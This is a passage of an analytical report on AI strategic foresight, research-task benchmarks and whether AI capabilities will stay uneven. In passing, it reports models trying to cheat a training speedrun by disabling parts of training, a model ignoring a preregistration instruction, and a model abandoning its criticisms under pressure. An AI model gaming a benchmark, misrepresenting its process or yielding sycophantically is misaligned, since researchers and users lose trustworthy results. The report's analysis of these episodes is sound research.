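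Earlier evidence covers a wider range of questions. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others, which found that pooled forecasts from several language models rivalled those of human crowds. They also cite Peterson and Wu's finding that entrepreneurs with more execution experience were worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market. So in people, too, skill at doing the work does not always come with skill at predicting how it will go.

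Csaszar and colleagues define strategic foresight as making accurate judgements about uncertain, high-stakes outcomes in advance. Their definition covers only the prediction part of foresight as defined in this report, not planning or the choice of aims. The models in their tournament also had no stake in the projects and could not affect the results.

### Predicting the effects of one's own acts

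A good forecaster can be wrong about what will happen if somebody acts on the forecast. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants, 40 well run and 60 badly run, and the well-run ones are much more likely to open a second branch.

| Invented figures | Opened a branch | Of these, profitable after three years | Didn't open one | Of these, profitable after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 30 | 24 (80%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
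| Badly run | 5 | 1 (20%) | 55 | 22 (40%) |
| All | 35 | 25 (71%) | 65 | 31 (48%) |

Overall, 56 of the 100 restaurants are profitable after three years. A forecaster who learns only that a restaurant has opened a branch should raise its estimate of the restaurant's chances from 56% to 71%, and would do well in a tournament as a result. But opening a branch makes both kinds of restaurant less likely to be profitable. Restaurants with branches are profitable more often because they tend to be well managed, so an owner who took the 71% as a reason to expand would be making a mistake.

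Statisticians write the forecaster's quantity as P(profit | branch), the probability of profit given that one observes a branch, and the owner's as P(profit | do(branch)), the probability if she opens one. In this example, knowing how well each restaurant is run would be enough to calculate the second from the first. In practice, many of the relevant causes are unrecorded. The Kickstarter tournament measured the first kind of probability. A model might have learned that projects with a polished video raise more money, but not whether adding one to a weak project would help.

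Consequences are also harder to predict when people respond to the person making the prediction. The Kickstarter backers didn't know about the forecasts and had no reason to prove them wrong, but the owner's competitor may act before she does, for example by signing a lease because he expects her to expand. To predict what he will do, she has to consider what he believes about her. His beliefs change with her behaviour, so if she always backs down from a price war, he will learn to start one.

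Csaszar and colleagues suggest that language models can be useful for predicting how people will respond in new situations, because they are trained on an enormous amount of text about how people react to one another. However, the total spending of thousands of backers is easier to predict than one opponent's actions, since individual quirks tend to cancel out in a crowd and a single opponent may be trying to be unpredictable.

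Predictions about one's own choices are also hard to score. If the owner decides against the branch, nobody will find out whether her forecast for it was right. She can check only her forecasts for the actions she chose, and she chose them because they looked good, so those forecasts will tend to be too optimistic. A fair test would have an agent forecast the results of several actions and then take one of them at random. That is easy in a game or a simulated business, but few owners would decide at random whether to sign a lease.

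## Judgement in long projects without quick feedback

A laboratory that spends six months on one idea rarely learns what the idea it rejected would have produced. Researchers therefore have to measure an AI system's judgement indirectly, by asking experts to grade its work, recording how often people have to take over from it, or comparing its results with what people achieve on the same budget.

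### Tasks that experts mark

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes both tasks as relevant to automating AI research.

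Designing an evaluation takes some foresight. The designer has to guess how a model might score well without having the ability being tested, and whether the test will still be hard enough when better models arrive. They can't check either guess when they finish the design.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The phrases about the bar are METR's own, while the remark about usefulness is a journalist's paraphrase, so the phrases are probably the better guide. Both statements can be true if models have improved enough to pass METR's bar, but the bar is lower than what its staff would use.

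That is progress towards a threshold, and Lewis's objection about scales doesn't undermine that kind of claim. It doesn't show how fast models are improving, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" could be close together or far apart. Newsroom America also gives no score for people on the same task. Many evaluations designed by people may be useless too, so without that comparison the result can't show how far models are behind. METR's staff are well placed to say what they need, but they marked the designs before anyone had used them, and a design that looks promising to an expert may still measure the wrong thing.

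The philosophy task did have a human comparison, and the models fell short of it. The task may be Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) used in September when it examined Opus 5.5 before release. That test draws on a collection of conceptual arguments that have already been rated. If the task compares a model's marks with people's ratings, a model could lose points for having different standards as well as worse ones, and philosophers themselves don't agree very reliably.

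The result still matters for training on work that no program can check, because models trained with a grading model that is worse than people at marking arguments would learn its mistakes.

Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read and mark the work for each new data point, and their standards may shift as they see more of it.

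### Success on delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, covers work that the company's researchers wanted done. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own and how long each task would have taken a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
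|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks, from 0.30 to 0.85, and rose by a factor of 3.6 for the longer tasks, from 0.15 to 0.54. Log-odds are a natural choice here because METR's logistic curve is a straight line on that scale, falling by the same amount each time the task length doubles. In March, each doubling lowered the agents' log-odds of success by 0.69. In October, it lowered them by 0.46, about a third less.

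This result depends on the scale, though. In percentage points, the gap between shorter and longer tasks grew slightly, from 10 to 11, so by that measure long tasks have not caught up at all. Log-odds are the better measure when success rates are low, since getting from 1% to 11% is usually a bigger step than getting from 45% to 55%.

The four numbers also allow a rough estimate of time horizons. If the typical task in each group lies at the logarithmic midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the October figures has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. So the length of task that agents complete half the time more than doubled, while the length they complete dependably barely changed. METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. The 80% estimates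 are less reliable because they lie far below the task lengths in the table, and each curve is fitted to only two points.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. This effect could be large. For example, if agents completed 70% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout, raising the routine share of delegated tasks from 22% to 60% would increase overall success from 23% to 46%, the same rise seen for the shorter tasks.

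Changes in what people delegate could also hide progress. People tend to give an agent harder work once they trust it with easier work, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* provides some evidence of this from OpenAI's earlier data for January to August. Researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks over that period, yet measured success generally rose in several categories of difficulty. Easier work is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement. OpenAI could settle the matter by rerunning its March tasks with its October agents.

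### Which work the agents did well

The averages don't show the wide differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report that appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

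| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems, which run finished models | 25% |

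Code for running models is at the bottom of the table even though programmers can get quick feedback by running tests, which suggests that quick feedback isn't all that matters. One possible reason is that this code has to work inside a large system with many users, where a change that passes its own tests may slow down or break something elsewhere. The kinds of work also differ in length, and checking on a training run may often be a short job. Without success rates for tasks of equal length, the table can't show which kind of work demands the most foresight.

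It also contains little of the work that demands the most judgement. OpenAI's earlier data sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained rare. Nobody can calculate a success rate for decisions that researchers don't delegate, so the best available evidence on those is the researchers' own opinions.

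Two news reports suggest that people still have the advantage over AI agents in research judgement. TechRadar lists research judgement, experiment planning, software quality and reliable results among the agents' remaining weaknesses. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, some researchers said the agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

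Researchers still value the agents highly. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey, staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. These questions were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when jobs are actually at stake. But the answers fit a division of labour in which people decide what to try and agents carry out much of the work.

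That division may put more strain on human judgement as the agents do more, because somebody has to decide what they should work on and whether to believe what they report. By October, the typical researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days every day.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea and models only with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.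 Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, as Infobae reports.

This is a real change in about ten weeks, but the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. Researchers have an obvious reason to remember an idea as their own. They may also give an agent too much credit, since a remark can prompt useful thinking without being a good idea itself.

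Having ideas is also different from knowing which ones to pursue. If an agent suggests fifty changes to a training method and one is excellent, it has contributed something valuable, but the researcher who picks out that change has exercised the judgement. One pre-training researcher said he was better at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all confident that this advantage would last.

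### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Newsroom America notes that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from the company's own employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means. The writer Ramez Naam takes this as evidence that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compares the 80% time horizon on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizon that benchmarks would predict. For that prediction, he uses an extrapolation that converts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index into a METR time horizon, as well as the original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress.

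| Source of the expected 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Extrapolation for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The extrapolation in the last row gives 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 12-minute figure is close to the 16 minutes that the logistic curve gave for October, which is some evidence that Naam has read OpenAI's data sensibly. The fairest comparison, which is for the same model, still shows a very large gap.

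Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The March and October results support him at 80% success, where the horizon hardly moved. They support him much less at 50%, where the horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's original estimate of seven. Much of the slow growth he describes is therefore slow growth in reliability.

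Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something the data can't show, or leave out information that nobody could guess. Such tasks count against the agent even though a person would fail too, and they lower the 80% horizon the most. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. That correction is large, but far smaller than a factor of 33. More than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks would have to be impossible to bring the 80% horizon up to the 6 or 7 hours that the extrapolation predicts for the same model.

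Another objection is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from. Using it certainly adds uncertainty, because a general index stands in for a measurement that METR finds difficult even when it tests a model directly. Even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of four, the expected horizon would still be eight times the one at OpenAI, so the objection weakens the exact ratios more than it weakens Naam's conclusion.

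The suggestion that Anthropic is simply far ahead of the other two companies is harder to assess. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could have helped other developers move faster. Infobae reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure measures the pace of progress and can't be converted into a time horizon. Anthropic has also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, but a person supervised that work, and none of the measured tasks ran entirely without human involvement. Anthropic may be ahead, but outsiders have no comparable figures to check this.

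Part of the 33-fold gap may also come from differences in how task length was measured. OpenAI presumably estimated how long a task would take one of its own researchers, who already know the company's code. METR mostly timed people who were new to the task, and on fixes to METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same were true at OpenAI, a task recorded as 12 minutes long would take an outsider between one and three and a half hours, and the gap would shrink to between about two-fold and seven-fold.

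This adjustment doesn't make the agents more useful to an employer, but it changes what we can infer about foresight from the gap, because an agent that fails for lack of local knowledge may plan well once it has that knowledge. Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided at work, but less evidence that poor judgement is the reason.

### What a research budget buys

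Few of METR's original tasks involved a limited budget, but METR has since proposed a measure based on one. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would produce the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the person is the better buy above it. The calculation includes the costs of running the AI, computing for experiments and human labour.

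METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

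Six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then worked alone from a version that was already highly optimised. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

At METR's price for human work, $10,000 should buy a gain of about 4%, so people would have beaten even the best agent at the full budget. The highest horizon, $3,300, presumably belongs to Opus 4.8, which gained the most. With that amount, people would have gained about 1.3%, and an agent with that horizon must have gained the same. If Opus 4.8 spent its whole budget, the remaining $6,700 bought only about another 0.2%. In that case, it found some improvements early and then mostly ran out, as one would expect of a researcher who can carry out ideas but has trouble finding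 new directions.

The contest's maintainer had a similar impression of the ideas. He thought about 70% of them could in principle be added to the project, and he called one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". He saw most of the others as adjustments to existing settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end of a run.

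METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and its figures are hard to reconcile. A 33-fold increase in speed amounts to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, those gains would have cost nearly $900,000, but METR estimates that the total human effort cost about $250,000. The early gains may have been much cheaper than the later ones. If $2,500 is too low a price for progress on such a well-optimised program, the comparison makes the agents look worse than they are.

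Quick feedback also makes the test easier. A training run takes a couple of minutes, so an agent can soon find out whether an idea worked. It still has to judge which ideas are worth the money, but it can make that choice repeatedly, unlike a laboratory choosing its main project for the next year.

METR's published results also leave out newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, and don't cover people working alongside AI, which is how most researchers use it. METR found in earlier work that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it, although in theory people who choose well when to use an agent should do better than either the person or the agent alone.

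METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of such mixed work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Participants could also measure their progress at any time by running the program. People directed the work in both groups, so Fable 5 could have saved them all that time without being better than Opus 4.6 at deciding what to try.

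## Reasons to expect the unevenness to last

In METR's pilot study, people decided what to try and the models did much of the work. Several writers expect that division of labour to last, but they disagree about why. The cause matters because only some of the proposed causes would hold back strategic foresight in particular.

### Toner's four causes

Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of a talk from October 2025, argues against two common expectations. One is that AI will soon be able to replace any remote worker, so employers won't have to adapt to its weaknesses. The other is that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, doesn't call either view obviously wrong. But she thinks four differences between tasks could keep AI uneven:

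- Some tasks are much easier to verify than others. Reinforcement learning has brought rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but nobody has a good way to score a business strategy whose results are years away.
- Some work comes with its context already written down. A codebase is text that a model can read, whereas a colleague who manages Toner's research funds has to know which official guidance is out of date and whom to ring for an exception.
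- Some settings have adversaries. Nobody tries to trick a scientist's research assistant, but hackers will try to trick an AI system that is open to the web, and so will an enemy in war.
- Some work is physical, or depends on physical experience. Her husband, a chemist, could have got advice over a video call from a senior colleague, but that advice would have drawn on decades of building and repairing equipment.

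Verification has the most evidence, including the extra gains that came from rewarding conversation directly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very intelligent and very unwise. He says it solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. In *AI #189*, he says AI systems are good at "the type of research taste we can measure". These are one writer's impressions, but they are what we would expect if training improved whatever a grader could score. The weakness isn't inevitable, though. In testimonials that Anthropic published, users praised its latest models for understanding what they intended.

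Lack of context, unlike difficulty of verification, may explain why OpenAI's agents did worst on code for serving models. Developers are paying to supply context. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a company, backed by more than $4 billion, to send engineers into other businesses, where they learn how the work gets done and fit AI to it. *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models* (Nuthalapati, 2026) cites this and a similar venture by Anthropic as evidence that people who can make AI work inside a business are now scarcer than AI itself. The ventures support Toner's guess that a system built for Georgetown's finances would have to be rebuilt for the next organisation. They are also a reason to expect lack of context to become a smaller obstacle, since a lot of money now depends on removing it.

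Adversaries make unevenness more harmful because they can look for the weak spots. Suppose an agent handles 99% of requests safely. An attacker who tries 200 independent variations has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the agent fails a tenth as often, the attacker's chance is still 18%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz) describes how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after release, because of one such weakness in its safeguards. The episode shows that adversaries can still limit how people use a very capable model, but it provides little evidence on whether a model can outplan an opponent. The four-in-a-row study had opponents, but only for one short game at a time, whereas a business competitor can study an agent's habits for months.

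The physical cause looks weaker than it did in 2025. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can control robots on tasks it never trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. In a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But Toner had in mind the kind of experience that tells someone why a home-made instrument keeps failing, which is very different from being able to unscrew a cap.

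Toner warns against concluding from this that progress will be slow. Jaggedness could last even as AI causes great disruption and eventually becomes better than people at most or all things. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature predictably evens out, but the fluid first goes through violent and complicated patterns, and people living through the transition will care most about its equivalent of those patterns. She would therefore focus less on where the trends end and more on the order in which abilities arrive, how far apart they arrive, and how intensively people can use each one.

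Toner argues that if AI improves unevenly, people who want to use it for safety research or defence against pandemics should push those uses now, so that they end up among AI's strengths. They could wait for better models if AI improved evenly. She also expects teams of people and AI to stay useful for longer, because people can make up for AI's weaknesses.

### Bottlenecks and sudden jumps

In *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), Ethan Mollick agrees that jaggedness will remain but expects it to produce sudden jumps. He was responding to a popular diagram by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI's abilities grow so fast that even the weakest soon exceed any person's, so the unevenness hardly matters. Mollick replied that some weak abilities might not grow much at all. He cited a study that measured several abilities in successive models and found rapid gains in reading, mathematics, general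 knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory.

Even a small weakness can stop AI from taking over a whole job. In one example, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. The system was more accurate than human reviewers overall. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases, even though such cases accounted for less than 1% of the errors.

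Bottlenecks produce both long delays and sudden jumps. Suppose a job has six stages, all of which must succeed. An AI system succeeds at five of them 99% of the time and at the sixth 20% of the time, so it completes the whole job 19% of the time. Making the first five stages perfect would raise the overall success rate only to 20%. Improving the sixth to 90% instead would raise it to 86%.

Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. Developers concentrate on such weaknesses once they become obvious, as they did with mathematics. Mollick gives the example of presentation slides. Models had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and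 the slides improved abruptly.

Foresight may have the same structure, since it requires planning, prediction and judgement together. If judgement is the bottleneck, better planning and prediction will barely improve an agent's long-term results, but those results could improve quickly once judgement does. Slow progress so far would therefore be weak evidence of slow progress later. However, Mollick's account is hard to refute, because it can explain any remaining failure as a bottleneck and any sudden success as the end of one.

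### What remained in November 2026

Eleven months later, Mollick judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's new model was "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still found important gaps, but wrote that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a game console, though he could find no public instructions for doing so. It learned how to use the lights and the knob by studying the software that came with the keyboard, and then it made six games. It could do this without instructions because the context it needed existed in digital form.

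Mollick also asked the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The model gave the plan a 20% to 40% chance of success. He stopped before launching the business, so nobody knows whether that forecast was accurate, or whether the model could have adapted when customers didn't respond as predicted.

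The clearest failure of judgement came when Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He wanted something fun, but the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

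A research project went wrong in a similar way. The model chose a good question, whether cheaper company registration leads to more real businesses, and found suitable data. But it responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, which means publishing the methods before seeing the results. It didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after earlier results were in. Failing to follow a plain instruction is a simple error rather than a matter of taste, so Mollick slightly overstates the progress when he says simple errors are no longer the issue.

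Whether the unevenness has lasted depends partly on what "jagged" means. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick using "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for models that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that an expert often had to work out where they could be trusted. Mollick was still using the term in November 2026, but the weaknesses he now describes are mostly in judgement. The overall profile may therefore be getting smoother while the gap between skill and judgement becomes easier to see.

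Anthropic's own testing suggests that the judgement problem has persisted while the amount of useful work its models can do has grown. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's report on an exercise in which expert teams worked on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet "like previous models", Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was.

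When Fable 5 came out in June, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said it had judgement and taste that earlier models lacked. He works for the company that sells it, and even if he is right, a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of an expert. Mollick doesn't predict that the gap will last. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously, how long it will last".

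The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* predicts that the unevenness will last for a commercial reason. The essay argues that good taste means rejecting most things, while companies make more money from products that accommodate everyone. Its author sent the essay to Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and then withdrew all of them when he argued back. He was judging criticism of his own work, so the model's criticisms may have been right. Even so, giving way under pressure would be a serious fault in a strategic adviser. But the commercial argument applies to products for the general public, and a laboratory might still want to train a stubborn research strategist for its own use.

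An older explanation for the unevenness is that evolution shaped human minds for abilities that AI has no special talent for. However, as Dominic Coey notes in *On Jaggedness*, AI has steadily caught up in those abilities, including recognising faces and using language. If scientific judgement also comes from evolution, as he thinks plausible, that is no reason to expect AI to stay bad at it.

### Learning from experience

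The weakness in memory that Mollick described in 2025 has a technical cause. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that store a model's knowledge and skill. Developers normally stop adjusting them before release, so a model begins its hundredth project with the same weights as its first. The restaurant owner, however, remembers her first bad winter when she makes later decisions. If good strategy depends mostly on years of such experience, a model that can't accumulate any will fall further behind her the longer they both work.

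A model can keep experience in its context, the text it can see while working. Longer contexts help with a project, but they still hold far less than a career's worth of experience. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025) traces the growth in context length from 32,000 word fragments (roughly 25,000 words) for the original GPT-4 to 400,000 (about 310,000 words at the same ratio) for GPT-5. If the owner reads, hears and says 20,000 words a day, GPT-5's context could hold about 16 days of her working life.

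With written notes, a system can already complete work much larger than its context. In Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, a researcher describes giving the model a paper to rewrite and leaving it alone for nearly 15 hours. It divided the work among more than 80 agents, checked over 120 primary sources and used more than 8 million word fragments, far more than GPT-5 could hold at once. By its own account, it used nearly half of those on checking, which nobody had told it to do. But notes are better for recording facts than for improving judgement. A model that overestimates the originality of its ideas may write the same overestimate into its notes and then rely on it.

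The more direct remedy is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights after release. Its main difficulty is "forgetting", where learning something new damages what the model knew before. The problem is manageable in some narrow settings. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied programs that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations arrived over five years. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But these programs are not language models, and they only have to predict one kind of event.

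Work on language models is at an earlier stage. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that teaches an existing model about new events. Another language model writes practice material, such as news articles and questions with right and wrong answers, and the first model trains on it. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035 so that no model would already know the answers. Gemma 3 trained with Synapse answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for one of the best alternative methods, and the advantage was especially large on questions about how several events affected one another. Database lookup still worked better for exact figures, and nobody has yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

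An experiment described in a preprint of 16 November 2026 went further and let a model edit its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model had practice mathematics problems with graded answers and could test each edit before submitting it. In the main set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, as they should when a system learns from experience.

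These experiments also supply the right answers, which are rarely available in strategy. If the owner's second branch loses money in its first winter, she can't tell whether the cause was the location, the weather or the new chef. A model that updated its weights after that winter could easily learn the wrong lesson. People have the same difficulty, as the finding about experienced entrepreneurs suggests. AI might even have an advantage, because copies of one model could run a thousand restaurants and learn from all of them. The lack of on-the-job learning is a good reason to expect current models to lag in long projects inside a particular organisation, but a weaker reason to expect the lag to last once weight updates become reliable.

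### Weak generalisation

Other forecasters attribute the problem to how models learn, because they think models generalise much less from what they have seen than people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued something similar. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) turns the argument into a list of testable predictions.

In Ruthenis's view, a language model can solve only problems whose solutions appeared in its training data and a small range of variations on them. A model can therefore solve one problem and fail a very similar one, even if any person who could solve the first could solve the second. On this view, models seem to generalise widely only because people don't realise how much the training data contains. Agents should then start to fail in long projects as the work moves further from anything they have memorised.

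For a while, events seemed to support him. In August 2025, Second Thoughts wrote that truly agentic AI seemed further away than it had 16 months before, despite the progress in between. Results since then have been much less favorable to his case.

| What Ruthenis predicted in early 2025 | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning won't generalise meaningfully beyond work that is easy to verify | Training on mathematics made a small model much better at open-ended requests, though direct training on conversation did more | Partly contradicted |
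| Agents will fail outside the environments they trained for | Leading models do well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although developers may have trained them on similar ones | Largely contradicted |
| Agents can't stay on target once a task becomes complex | Fable 5 worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long | Contradicted for work lasting hours, untested for years |
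| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | OpenAI published solutions to 90 of 500 leading open problems in mathematics | Contradicted in mathematics |
| Models won't easily learn to recognise good ideas | Fable 5.2 didn't notice its own failures of taste, and Anthropic found its sister model poor at judging novelty | Still standing |

Mollick's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* provides the evidence on long tasks, and Mowshowitz reports the mathematical results. His prediction that GPT-5 would be a disappointing step is harder to judge, because he was thinking of a model that improved mainly by learning from more text, and he already suspected that OpenAI would use the name for something else.

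Mathematics is the strongest evidence against the picture of scattered points, because the solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, but added that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail too. OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of computing per problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, also reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. Most of those 500 problems remain open, so mathematics isn't "solved", but by Ruthenis's own standard the bear case is now much less secure.

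His claim about recognising good ideas has held up better. When people brainstorm with a model, he wrote, they pick out the promising suggestions and then credit the model for them. Choosing the suggestions looks like a small contribution, but it is essential. The open problems in mathematics partly fit this description, because mathematicians had already decided they were worth solving. So does Mollick's literature course, where each improvement began with a person noticing that something was wrong.

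Ruthenis still expects somebody to discover a different approach that does generalise, at a rough guess within 5 to 15 years, and thinks that by default everyone would die less than a year later.

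## Reasons to expect the unevenness to fade

Some forecasters think AI systems will do much of the search for an approach that generalises better, which could make the wait much shorter than Ruthenis's 5 to 15 years. Others reach early dates by extending trends, and some distrust slow forecasts because such forecasts have underestimated AI before. Most of their evidence concerns programming and other technical work, so they need a further argument to apply it to foresight.

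### AI research done by AI

AI research is largely technical work on computers. Systems that are good at such work could therefore speed it up and help to produce better systems, which would speed it up again. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the research into four stages, and a fifth step closes the loop:

1. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue.
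2. They design experiments, which includes writing code and collecting data.
3. They run the experiments and watch for failures.
4. They analyse the results, which may suggest new ideas.
5. The developer trains a new model using whatever worked, and that model helps with the next round.

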